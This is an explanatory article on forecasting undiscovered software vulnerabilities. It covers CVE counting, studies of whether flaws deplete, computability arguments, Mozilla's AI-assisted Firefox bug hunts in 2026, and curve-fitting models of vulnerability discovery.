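# Forecasting undiscovered software vulnerabilities and using what-if analysis to plan for them

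## What does it mean to forecast a vulnerability nobody has found?

Vulnerability forecasting means estimating security flaws in software before anyone has found them or made them public. A forecast may cover how many flaws a program contains, which parts of the code contain them, or how many will become known next year. In what-if analysis, a companion method, the analyst assumes that a particular flaw exists and that an attacker uses it, then works out the damage and which defences would limit it. Software makers use these methods to decide how long to keep testing. Network operators use them to plan staffing for repairs and to arrange their systems so that one serious flaw does not bring down everything.

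### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw or condition that lets someone break a system's security policy, the rules about who may see, change or use what. This is close to the definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of flaws. That definition also covers implicit policies that nobody has written down.

This makes vulnerabilities hard to count. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) points out that organisations have different policies, so the same behaviour can be a service in one and a vulnerability in another. For example, a DNS server, which turns website names into numerical addresses, should answer anyone on the internet if its owner set it up for the public, but not if it was meant for one office. Spring also distinguishes a flaw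 in a product from its installed instances. A word processor with one flaw, running on ten thousand computers, has one product vulnerability and ten thousand instances. People who search for flaws mostly count product vulnerabilities, while people who repair them mostly count instances.

The catalogue is called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The CVE Program says the abbreviation alone is ambiguous because it can mean an identifier, a record, the whole list or the organisation. In everyday use, "a CVE" is one entry, with an identifier such as CVE-2026-21385 and a short description of the flaw.

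An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Definitions of "zero-day" vary. The broad definition, which suits planning, covers any flaw that an attacker could use while the vendor either does not know of it or has no fix. Ear (2025), in *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks*, requires only that the developers be unaware of the flaw, and by that definition nearly every large program contains many zero-days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on that company's threat research, uses the term only for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them, which are far fewer. The same report uses "n-day" for a flaw that the vendor has already patched and disclosed.

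An undiscovered vulnerability is one that nobody is *known* to have found, though an attacker may have found it and kept it secret.

### The life of one flaw

Larkspur is an imaginary file-transfer server that businesses use to send large documents. In 2021 a programmer at the vendor writes the function that reads the names of uploaded files and forgets to limit their length. A name that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, so an attacker could use one to plant instructions there. Every release from then on contains the flaw, and nobody notices it for five years.

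In the spring of 2026 a researcher sends the server large amounts of malformed input, a technique called fuzzing. The server crashes, and she works out why. She reports the flaw privately to the vendor. Disclosure policies commonly provide for an embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. The vendor is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation allowed to assign CVE identifiers, so it reserves one for the flaw. On the agreed day it releases the patch and a public advisory. Under the CVE Program's rules, it then has 72 hours to publish the CVE record.

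From that moment customers and attackers have the same information. While customers test and install the patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see which lines changed, then write an exploit to use against anyone who hasn't updated. According to Greig, Google's researchers think AI tools may have made this comparison easy enough for attackers to prefer it to hunting for new zero-days.

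Real flaws often go through these steps in a different order. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) joined two public databases and found a median of 51 days between the assignment of an identifier and its publication. The mean was 162 days, because some identifiers wait for years. The paper also cites an analysis in which 80% of exploits came before the CVE was published, by 23 days on average. Attackers were already exploiting CVE-2026-21385, a memory flaw in Qualcomm chips, when the fix came out. According to Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat*, Google's Android security team had reported the flaw to Qualcomm on 18 December, and Qualcomm later listed 234 affected chipsets, all under that single CVE.

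### Five quantities that people confuse

"How many vulnerabilities does Larkspur have?" could be any of five questions. The numbers below are invented.

| Quantity | Larkspur | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws present in the code today | 400 | How well the vendor wrote and repaired the code |
| Flaws findable with a given effort | 60, for two testers in six months | The testers' hours, skill and tools |
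| Flaws that will get a CVE next year | 45 | Who searches, and what they and the vendor report |
| Flaws that attackers will exploit next year | 1 | Attackers' aims and costs |
| Flaws that matter to one hospital using Larkspur | 4 | How the hospital has set up and connected its server |

Nobody can observe the 400. Even if the vendor fixed them all, it would have no way to know it had finished, so an estimate of this number can be useful but can't be tested directly. The 60 is meaningful only when stated with the testing effort it assumes. With a better tool, the same two testers might find 150, even if Larkspur's code stayed the same.

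The 45 is the easiest to check, because anyone can count the entries on 31 December. That count can be lower than the number of discoveries, because two researchers may report the same flaw, or the vendor may find a minor one in its own testing and fix it in the next release without telling anyone. The CVE Program's rules call for disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when outsiders need to act on it, so the vendor can leave other flaws undisclosed.

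Exploitation is rare by comparison, but estimates of how rare differ. The security company VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4% or so, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, well under half a percent of the disclosures in that period. The two organisations evidently count different things. An exploited flaw also need not be among the 45, since attackers sometimes use one that nobody ever reports.

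The hospital's 4 is a separate judgement. Suppose the year's most notorious Larkspur flaw lets attackers break in through the web portal, which this hospital has switched off. That flaw hardly matters to the hospital, but an obscure one in the document converter matters a great deal, because the converter handles patient letters and is exposed to the internet. A June 2026 directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applies similar reasoning. It tells federal agencies to rank patches by how exposed the machine is, whether there is evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much attackers gain if it works.

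Most confusion comes from treating the number of reported vulnerabilities as the number present. A jump from 45 to 90 Larkspur CVEs may mean that the code got worse or that people searched it more thoroughly.

### What moves the public counts

Software quality affects the counts, because a program with more flaws will tend to produce more reports if the searchers and the rules stay the same. But both change, and in 2026 those changes have greatly affected the total.

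Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The totals depend partly on the tracker, since CVE.ICU's count for the current year was 97,664 the next morning. The increase does not mean that programmers became twice as careless in a year.

In the early months the cause was largely clerical. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) compared each organisation's CVE count for January to April with the same months of 2025. GitHub, the code-hosting company, went from 785 CVEs to 4,313, in large part because it was giving CVE identifiers to old advisories that had existed only under its own numbering. VulnCheck went from 26 to 837 by taking on flaws that no other organisation had claimed. Patchstack, which catalogues flaws in WordPress plugins, fell from 3,219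 to 1,828, but this 43% drop is not good evidence that the plugins became safer. The counts also depend on when organisations publish. Weekends accounted for only 8.1% of publications, and 619 entries appeared on 25 March because several organisations released batches on the same day.

Later in the year, search effort became the main factor. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, quoted by Cornelißen, says that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Firefox is a small example. Gamblin reports that an Anthropic model found 271 old bugs, which Mozilla patched in Firefox 150. Finding them made the browser safer, even though it made its record look worse. Mozilla published 176 CVEs from January to April, so bugs and catalogue entries do not match one to one. Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team at FIRST, an international association of security response teams, told SecurityBrief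 in June that people had become much better at finding software flaws, and that software had not suddenly become less secure.

The number of CVE entries also depends on the rules for splitting and merging them. If three products share the library that contains Larkspur's filename bug, the CVE Program requires one CVE for all three. If three vendors each made the same mistake in their own code, it recommends three. Numbering authorities that cannot decide whether something is a vulnerability should lean towards assigning an identifier. These rules are sensible for a catalogue, but a curve that a forecaster fits to the entries will reflect the rules as well as the vulnerabilities.

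### Before and after disclosure

Leverett and colleagues, then at Airbus, sort the research into three streams by what the forecaster starts from. One stream uses past scans of existing computers and networks to forecast how many known CVEs the next scan will find. For flaws not yet public, the useful distinction is between the other two streams.

Pre-disclosure forecasting uses the source code or the finished program to estimate how many flaws remain, where they are, or how much work it would take to find them. It mainly serves developers, who want to remove the flaws before release. Post-disclosure forecasting uses the history of CVEs to estimate how many more will appear in a given period and what it will take to repair them. It mainly serves whoever installs the patches. For Larkspur, pre-disclosure forecasting tries to estimate the 400 and the 60, and post-disclosure forecasting the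 45 and the 1. Despite its name, a post-disclosure forecast of next year's total includes flaws that nobody has found yet, but only as future CVE entries.

Two well-known tools cover only vulnerabilities that have been disclosed. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *CISA KEV*. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published CVE within 30 days, as the SANS Internet Storm Center explains. The June 2026 version scores more than 318,000 CVEs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Larkspur's filename bug went unnoticed for five years, and during that time it could not have had a KEV entry or an EPSS score.

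They are better for estimating how many of a large number of new CVEs need defenders' attention. Gamblin called a CVE "actionable" if it was in KEV or had an EPSS score above 10%, and projected that under 1% of the entries from GitHub and VulnCheck for the rest of 2026 would qualify. Exploitation has still grown. Google counted 141 cases in eight months, already more than its 127 for all of 2025, and the monthly rate is about two-thirds higher.

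### Forecasts and what-if analysis

A forecast attaches a number or a probability to something uncertain. For example, it might predict that Larkspur will get 45 CVEs next year, with a 90% chance of between 30 and 70. What-if analysis assumes the uncertain event has happened and works out what follows. Suppose an attacker controls the hospital's Larkspur server. He can immediately read the patient letters on it. He also finds a stored password, which opens the billing database unless a firewall blocks the server from reaching it. Next year's events can show that the forecast was poor, but a year without such an attack wouldn't refute the scenario, because the scenario doesn't predict one. Analysts can check the scenario by testing its steps, for instance by trying the password on the database.

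A question containing "if" can still ask for a forecast rather than a what-if analysis. Leverett and colleagues look forward to questions such as how likely an exploit is within three months if the next CVE in a product is a memory-corruption flaw. The answer would be a conditional forecast. They also imagine a submarine that carries some vendor's software and cannot receive patches for a year, and ask how many vulnerabilities will emerge in that software during the voyage. A what-if analyst would instead assume that one of those vulnerabilities lets an intruder into the submarine's navigation display, and ask what else the intruder could reach from there.

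Planners use forecasts and what-if scenarios together because each provides information the other lacks. A forecast of 45 flaws helps them set a repair budget but doesn't show where to add defenses. Scenarios can show that, but an analyst can invent a thousand of them, and the method provides no way to choose the few worth spending money on.

In a dissertation at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, Ear recommends combining what-if analysis with forecasts of where undiscovered vulnerabilities may be present in space systems. His example is an attack on the Terra satellite, in which intruders gained full control by way of the ground station, through a vulnerability that nobody has disclosed. It may not have been a zero-day, but Ear treats it as one for the sake of argument. He argues that an unknown flaw can make an attack more likely, by giving attackers a new way in, and more harmful,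 by letting them use further techniques once inside. Such an attack can also be hard to detect afterwards, and investigators reportedly found no trace of compromise in Terra's ground station. Ear adds that a tool offering both what-if analysis and forecasts must report the uncertainty of its own model.

That last demand depends on the distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, as in the roll of a die, and statistical methods work well for it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more calculation may not reduce it. Ear notes that if every estimate is biased in the same direction, averaging them doesn't remove the bias. Ten models trained on the CVE counts of 2024 and 2025 would tend to make similar forecasts for 2026, with similar errors. Ear also found that two existing risk tools for space systems, The Aerospace Corporation's Notional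 Risk Scores and the Counterspace Threat Assessment Process, don't quantify their uncertainty.

His own proposal for zero-days is one paragraph long and contains no forecasting algorithm, so it is better read as a specification than as a method. Following it would still change the hospital's forecast from "45 flaws, give or take" to a range that holds if people keep searching Larkspur much as they do now, with a warning that the range is of little use for a year in which they search much harder.

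## Is the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities finite?

Suppose Larkspur's vendor can afford one large security project next year. It could pay testers to look for the remaining flaws. Or it could build an updater that gets patches to every customer within a day, and divide the server into compartments so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others. If only a few dozen flaws remain, the testers might find nearly all of them. If there are hundreds of thousands, removing a hundred will hardly hinder an attacker, and the second project is the better choice. Spring describes the same choice for companies and governments, which is to find and remove flaws if the supply is small, or to invest in quick patching and resilient systems if it is large and will stay large.

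### Sparse or dense

Security researchers often ask whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense". Spring quotes two answers from 2014. Dan Geer believed that vulnerabilities were scarce enough for someone to corner the world market in them, which would fail if sellers could always find more. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly spread, and that practices which remove many of the easy ones greatly improve a program's security. Careful work on the code is worthwhile on either view, so the two disagree less than "sparse" and "dense" suggest.

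Five years later, Geer estimated the number of new vulnerabilities in a column for the computing association USENIX (2019). He supposed that the world produces 100 billion lines of new code a year, with 40 mistakes per thousand lines, and that 1% of the mistakes are vulnerabilities. That makes 40 million new vulnerabilities a year, while the CVE catalogue gained only 14,714 entries in 2017. Geer admitted that every factor is a rough guess, and figures from the testing company Veracode would cut the 1% to 0.25%. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, there would still be far more flaws than anyone could buy up or fix. For the world's software as a whole, the supply is endless in practice because people keep writing more. A single program differs because its code is fixed at any moment and its maker can keep removing flaws.

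### Does fixing flaws use them up?

If repairs deplete the supply, the remaining flaws should be harder to find, and discoveries in an old program should slow down. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla looked for that slowdown and could not establish it.

He took 1,391 flaws from ICAT, a US government database, and used the release date of the earliest affected version to estimate when each flaw had entered the software. For four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, he found no significant overall decline in discoveries as the release aged. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software. Of the groups for 1997 to 2000, only the one for 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, which he knew would exaggerate any depletion, he got a best-case estimate of about two and a half years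 for the half-life of a vulnerability. He couldn't rule out the worst case, in which the rate of discovery never falls and the number of flaws is "effectively infinite".

The size of the supply matters here because announcing a flaw, even with a patch, tells attackers about it while many machines are still unpatched. Let *C*pub be the harm from attacks after an announcement, *C*priv the extra harm if an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it in secret, and *p* the chance that somebody else will find it. Rescorla assumed that the somebody is always an attacker, which favours announcing. Even so, announcing lowers the expected harm only if

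*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If secret use does half as much harm as public use, *p* has to be above two thirds. For a typical flaw, *p* also can't exceed the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. If people will eventually find 60 of Larkspur's 400 flaws, *p* is at most 15%. If Larkspur had 40,000 flaws, *p* would be at most 0.15%, and a researcher who found one would do better not to disclose it. Rescorla advised the industry to put somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into patching and recovery.

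He did not think *p* was zero, since researchers sometimes find the same flaw twice. He thought it more likely that programs contain some obvious flaws, which people find repeatedly, and many others, of which searching finds only a small fraction.

Rescorla's evidence for slow depletion is weaker than it looks, because his data could miss a real decline. Discoveries fell in all four of his yearly groups, though in three of them the fall could have been chance. If Larkspur had 10,000 flaws and people removed 50 a year, the discovery rate would drop by half a percent a year, which is too small to detect in a few years of uneven counts. Growing search effort could hide a much larger drop. Rescorla acknowledged this problem. His only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also what he was trying to explain.

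### Fifteen versions of OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter used better data and reached a different answer. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, from version 2.3 in May 1998 through fourteen later versions until November 2005. They traced each flaw through the stored history of the source code to find the version that introduced it, whereas Rescorla had relied on a database's list of affected versions.

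The study calls flaws that were already in version 2.3 "foundational." New code can't add to this group, so a falling rate of discovery within it would be evidence of depletion.

Of the 140 flaws discovered, 87 (62%) were foundational. Since 61% of the lines in the last version had also survived unchanged from version 2.3, the old code wasn't necessarily worse. The median lifetime of the foundational flaws, counted from the release of version 2.3, was at least 2.6 years, because the figure leaves out any flaws still hidden in 2005.

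Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. A standard trend test also showed a statistically significant decline by the end of the sixth year. The two researchers then tried seven models of the discovery curve. Only one fitted acceptably, and it implied that people had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws, leaving about 42.

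The decline could also have happened because people lost interest in the old code. Vulnerability reports can't rule this out, since they don't record how many people searched or for how long. Effort and vulnerability counts can rise and fall together. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Ozment and Schechter also had to count some bundles of flaws as one, which they said might exaggerate the depletion. In a 2005 reply to Rescorla, Ozment fitted models to an earlier version of OpenBSD and warned that other models might fit the same data without showing any depletion.

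In his doctoral dissertation, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, Ozment (2007) again found a falling rate in OpenBSD. He also warned that a new tool or a new type of vulnerability can quickly make such estimates obsolete, which matters a great deal for 2026.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws from nine years of Firefox. They measured flaws per line separately for inherited code and for code new in each version. In both products, the figure for inherited code mostly fell, while the figure for new code fluctuated without a clear trend. This suggests that the products improved because people repaired the old code, not because programmers learned to make fewer mistakes.

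Shi and colleagues point out that the later years of that record look better than they should, because a flaw enters the data only after someone finds it. Mozilla's May 2026 post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, includes a Firefox flaw that was 20 years old. That flaw must have been present throughout the nine years that Shi and colleagues studied, but they could not have counted it.

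### Spring's argument from the theory of computing

Spring doubts that questions such as how many flaws a program has per line are well-formed. He argues from the theory of computing that any modern program always has more vulnerabilities to find.

He begins with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist.

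Spring next imagines a procedure that takes any program, any input and any state the program might reach, and labels the state secure or insecure. A state is roughly the full contents of the machine's memory at one moment. To know which states to label, the procedure would have to determine whether the program has a last state, and therefore whether it ever stops. A general vulnerability finder would thus solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either.

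Rice's theorem is broader. It rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. Breaking a given security policy is one such property.

Spring also tried to use "dense" in its mathematical sense, in which an ordered set is dense if there is always another element between any two. Fractions are dense (5/12 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, for example), but whole numbers are not. Vulnerabilities have no natural order, so Spring tried scoring states by how well they fit the security policy, but his scores either made vulnerabilities dense by definition or presupposed the answer. He dropped the mathematical definition and kept the everyday meaning, that there is always another vulnerability.

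The theorems show that no single method works on every program, but they leave open how many vulnerabilities any particular program has. A program that prints "hello" and stops can be free of vulnerabilities, and a reader can check it in a minute. Another program might have exactly seven. A vendor who fixed all seven would have removed every vulnerability, even though the vendor might never be able to prove it.

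The supply also looks endless if every dangerous input counts as a separate flaw. Infinitely many filenames are long enough to trigger Larkspur's old bug, but adding one missing length check stops them all. Spring accepts that equivalent crashes count as one vulnerability. Larkspur's source code is finite, so if each flaw corresponds to a particular set of faulty lines, the number of flaws must be finite too, although it could be very large.

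At one point Spring treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable". Programs are countable because each one is a finite text, so an infinite list could include them all, even if no algorithm can decide which of them are vulnerable.

### Endless input and finite code

Turing's theoretical machine has an endless tape to read and write on, while real computers have limited memory. Spring argues that the model still applies because a network connection or a person at a keyboard amounts to an endless tape. The connection limits how fast data can arrive, but not how much can arrive in total. Larkspur can keep receiving files for as long as it runs, so Turing's machine is the right model for it.

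He concedes that a program cut off from networks and people, with a fixed amount of memory, technically has a finite number of vulnerabilities. But nobody could check all its states. With 3.5 gigabytes of memory, the number of possible states has more than eight billion digits. Cryptographers consider a secret key safe from someone trying every possibility when the number of possible keys has 78 digits. Verification software can prove things about whole groups of states at once, which helps greatly but not enough. Even if it reduced each kilobyte of memory to one checked statement, the number of combinations would still have over a million digits.

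Nobody will ever test every state Larkspur can be in, but the number of states is a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities. Unlimited possible inputs give an attacker unlimited ways to reach the faulty lines of code, but they don't add more faulty lines.

Spring's paper gives a better reason to expect a continuing supply, which is that security policies change over time. Code that was harmless on an isolated office network may become vulnerable when its owner connects it to the internet, even if nobody has changed the code. Researchers also invent new kinds of attack, which break rules that everyone had taken for granted.

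His most drastic proposal is to build less powerful computer chips that can't run arbitrary programs. An alternative is to keep today's chips and write software, or at least the parts that handle input, in less powerful languages. That software would have a finite number of implementation flaws, and verification tools might remove them all, though design mistakes and chip flaws could remain. For ordinary software, he leaves open the more practical question of whether defenders can make the next flaw cost more to find than it is worth to an attacker. The answer doesn't depend on whether the supply is infinite, because even a program with only 50 flaws is unsafe if anyone can find one in an afternoon.

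### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, took the opposite view in its April 2026 post *The zero-days are numbered*. "The defects are finite," it wrote, adding that developers were entering a world in which they could find them all.

Mozilla's confidence came from two rounds of searching with Anthropic's AI models. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security-sensitive bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, released in February. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla had to deal with more than 100 bug reports in that round. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found the 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

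Mozilla argues that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, which limits how strange its flaws can be. Mozilla had not seen the models find any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This is some evidence that the variety of flaws is limited, but weaker evidence that the models will find them all, because a flaw too obscure for both the models and the experts would have gone unnoticed.

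The jump in fixes bears out Ozment's warning about new tools. Through 2025, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* gives 61 for February 2026 and 76 for March. April's 423 consisted of the 271, 41 from outside reporters, and 111 that Mozilla found internally by various means. A forecaster with only the 2025 figures would have had no reason to expect April's total.

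Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. It generally doesn't build an attack to confirm that such a bug is exploitable. Few of the bugs would have been enough for a break-in on their own. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws.

If the supply were running low, later releases should need fewer fixes. In May Mozilla said it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs, and its advisory for Firefox 151 that month listed further high-severity flaws (Mozilla, 2026). For Firefox 154, in August, Mozilla credited an OpenAI researcher with finding a high-severity flaw in the browser's WebAssembly code. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, included 167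 security patches. *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), from the Japanese news site Security NEXT, gives the severity breakdown as 108 high, 52 moderate, 7 low and none critical.

The 167 is hard to compare with Firefox 150's count because Mozilla has changed how it reports bugs it finds internally. In Firefox 150, it put 316 of these bugs under just three CVE identifiers. It has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each internally found memory-safety bug (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). This change alone could make Firefox 159 look much worse than Firefox 150 by CVE count.

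Mozilla fixed Firefox bugs at roughly the same rate before and after it moved to a faster release cycle in September. The number of fixes fell from at least 316 in one release to 167 in a later one, but the later release covered about two weeks of work instead of four. Mozilla brought out five releases in the ten weeks between Firefox 154 and 159, or one every two weeks on average, compared with one every four or five weeks before. The comparison is rough because Mozilla also ships fixes in small updates between the main releases.

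Six months after Mozilla's claim, the published counts give no clear sign that Firefox is running out of flaws, but they don't refute the claim either. Mozilla has kept searching with the newest AI models, and in May it was still concentrating on selected parts of the code. Better tools and searches of new parts of the code can keep the number of flaws found steady even as the number remaining falls.

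### Old flaws out, new flaws in

The totals also mix flaws of different ages. Besides the 20-year-old flaw, Mozilla fixed a 15-year-old bug in the code for labelling web forms. Other fixes may be to code only a few weeks old. Removing 167 flaws in a release is real progress if they are old, but may only keep pace with newly introduced flaws if they are recent.

A finite stock of flaws can keep producing discoveries forever if new flaws replace the ones removed. Suppose Larkspur starts the year with 400 flaws, the vendor finds and removes a tenth of them, and its programmers add 40 new ones. Larkspur ends the year with 400 again. If this repeats every year, the vendor can keep finding 40 flaws a year, even though Larkspur never contains more than 440 at once.

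Now suppose a better tool lets the vendor find a fifth of the stock each year. The first year's yield doubles to 80. Both the stock and the yield then shrink until the stock settles near 200 and the yield is back at 40. In the long run the yield depends on how many flaws programmers add, so it won't show that better searching has left fewer flaws for attackers.

Ozment and Schechter counted 140 flaws in OpenBSD, and 53 of them had arrived after version 2.3, even though the system has careful developers. Mozilla said in its May post that it planned to have its AI system scan each new patch as it enters the code. If that works, fewer new flaws should get in, and eventually fewer should be found. But Mozilla also warned, in a footnote to its April post, that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that its bugs could grow more complex faster than the tools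 for finding them improve.

Researchers could test Mozilla's claim fairly by repeating the OpenBSD study on Firefox. They would take Firefox 150 as the foundation version, use the source history to work out when each flaw found later was introduced, and count only those already present in that version. If each new model searched all of the old code and found fewer of these flaws than the last, Mozilla's claim would look much stronger. If the number found stayed steady, the result would favour Spring's advice.

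Larkspur's vendor can't wait for that result, but Mozilla's experience with Firefox can help it choose a project. Finding flaws now takes little effort, but fixing them still takes people, and more than 100 contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Geer had warned in his USENIX column that AI might find bugs faster than the market could absorb the fixes. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Without something like the updater, Larkspur's customers would benefit little from the flaws the testers find.

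Human researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects take their properties. Mozilla stopped fixing these flaws one at a time and changed the design to lock the templates by default. In the logs of the 2026 searches, its engineers saw many failed attempts by AI models to escape this way.

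## Can a product's discovery record be extrapolated to its total?

Larkspur's vendor can also use the dates on which people reported earlier flaws as evidence about those that remain. If reports came quickly for three years and have slowed since, the vendor could fit a curve to the record, extend it until it levels off, and treat that level as an estimate of the total. Subtracting the flaws already found would give an estimate of the number still hidden. A curve used this way is called a vulnerability discovery model.

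### Curves from reliability engineering

Engineers first drew such curves for ordinary bugs. Before releasing a program, a company tests it, logs each failure, repairs the fault behind it and continues testing. As long as the repairs work and introduce no new faults, failures become rarer, and a software reliability growth model describes how quickly. The company can use the model to estimate how many faults remain and decide when to release. Ross Anderson applied a model of this kind to security in 2002. In 2005, Alhazmi and Malaiya's *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* compared five models of vulnerability discovery on the records of three operating systems.

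In ordinary testing, a company knows how many testers it employs, but after release outsiders also search for vulnerabilities, and more of them do so when the program is popular. Most of the curves don't account for this. In the formulas below, *t* is the number of months since release, and the forecaster chooses values for the other letters to fit the discovery record.

| Curve | Flaws found by month *t* | Search effort | Depletion | Finite total? |
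|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *a* + *bt* | Steady | None | No |
| Goel-Okumoto | *N*(1 − e^(−*bt*)) | Steady | Each find leaves fewer to find | Yes, *N* |
| Musa-Okumoto | *a* ln(1 + *bt*) | Steady | Each find makes the next one harder | No |
| Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic | *B*/(1 + *C*e^(−*rt*)) | Grows as the program catches on, then falls | Fewer flaws remain | Yes, *B* |

If people found two flaws a month last year, a straight-line extrapolation predicts two a month in every later year.

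The Goel-Okumoto curve assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to turn up next month. If a program starts with 200 flaws and people find 5% of the remainder each month, they find an average of 10 in the first month, 9.5 in the second, and fewer each month after that. Rescorla tried this curve on the operating systems he studied when he looked for signs that their flaws were running out.

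Under the Musa-Okumoto curve, each find lowers the discovery rate by the same percentage, as might happen if people found the easy flaws first. The rate approaches zero but never reaches it, and the count grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Over a few years this curve can look almost the same as Goel-Okumoto, even though Goel-Okumoto levels off at *N*.

Alhazmi and Malaiya's own curve allows for changing effort. It makes the discovery rate proportional to the number of flaws found so far multiplied by the number left to find, using the number found as a proxy for the attention the program has attracted. Discoveries are rare while few people know the program, frequent once it is popular, and rare again when few flaws remain, which gives the curve an S shape.

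### A worked example

Suppose a mail program follows the logistic curve with *B* = 200, *C* = 19 and *r* = 0.1 a month. At release, the curve gives 200/(1 + 19) = 10 flaws already found. At month 24, e^(−2.4) is about 0.091, so the total found is 200/(1 + 19 × 0.091), or about 73. By month 48 it is about 173. Discovery is fastest around month 29, when people have found half of the 200 flaws and are finding five a month. By month 48 the rate has fallen to about 2.3 a month, and about 27 flaws remain.

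Those 27 are the flaws that people will still find, which may be far fewer than the flaws still in the code. The logistic curve levels off both because fewer flaws remain and because people lose interest in an ageing program, and the formula can't separate the two effects. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray report in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* that the discovery of flaws in Windows 98 slowed down, then picked up again after Microsoft released Windows XP. The two systems shared code, so people who searched XP also found flaws that had remained in Windows 98 through the slowdown.

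The curve did very well on Windows 95, which hardly anyone still used by 2005. It estimated a total of 49 vulnerabilities, and people had found 50. The other four models all failed the goodness-of-fit test. But a forecast is least useful for a system near the end of its life.

### One record, many totals

The mail program's constants were known from the start, but a real forecaster has only the discovery record. Early in a program's life, very different constants match that record equally well. A second curve, with *B* = 2,000, *C* = 199 and *r* = 0.093, illustrates this when compared with the mail program's curve.

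| Month | Flaws found, if the total is 200 | Flaws found, if the total is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 |
| 24 | 73 | 89 |
| 48 | 173 | 608 |

During the first year, the two curves are never more than half a flaw apart. Real monthly counts vary by much more than that, so twelve months of data can't show which curve is right. The total depends on where the curve starts to flatten, and neither curve starts to flatten in the first year.

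In Windows XP, for example, people had found 88 vulnerabilities by early 2005, at a fairly steady pace. Alhazmi and Malaiya found that a logistic curve with a total of 107.5 fitted this record acceptably, as did a Goel-Okumoto curve with a total of about 5,629. The best fit came from a curve on which the discovery rate keeps rising, so it has no finite total.

The logistic total proved far too low. Llansó and McNeil's *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments* tabulates yearly entries from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and the Windows XP entries for 2007 to 2014 alone add up to 493.

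The estimate of 5,629 isn't meaningful either. Alhazmi and Malaiya's fits gave almost exactly the same number for Windows 95 and for Red Hat Linux 6.2, a very different system. When a record is nearly straight, the data determine only *N* times *b*, the number of vulnerabilities found per month, which was about two for Windows XP. Halving *N* and doubling *b* gives almost the same line. The fitted *N* may reflect little more than the fitting software's starting value.

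### Estimating the total from the size of the program

A forecaster can narrow the range with information from outside the record. One candidate is vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. Alhazmi and colleagues distinguish the density of known vulnerabilities, which anyone can calculate, from the residual density of undiscovered ones. If similar programs end up with similar densities, an old program's known density gives a rough estimate of its successor's total.

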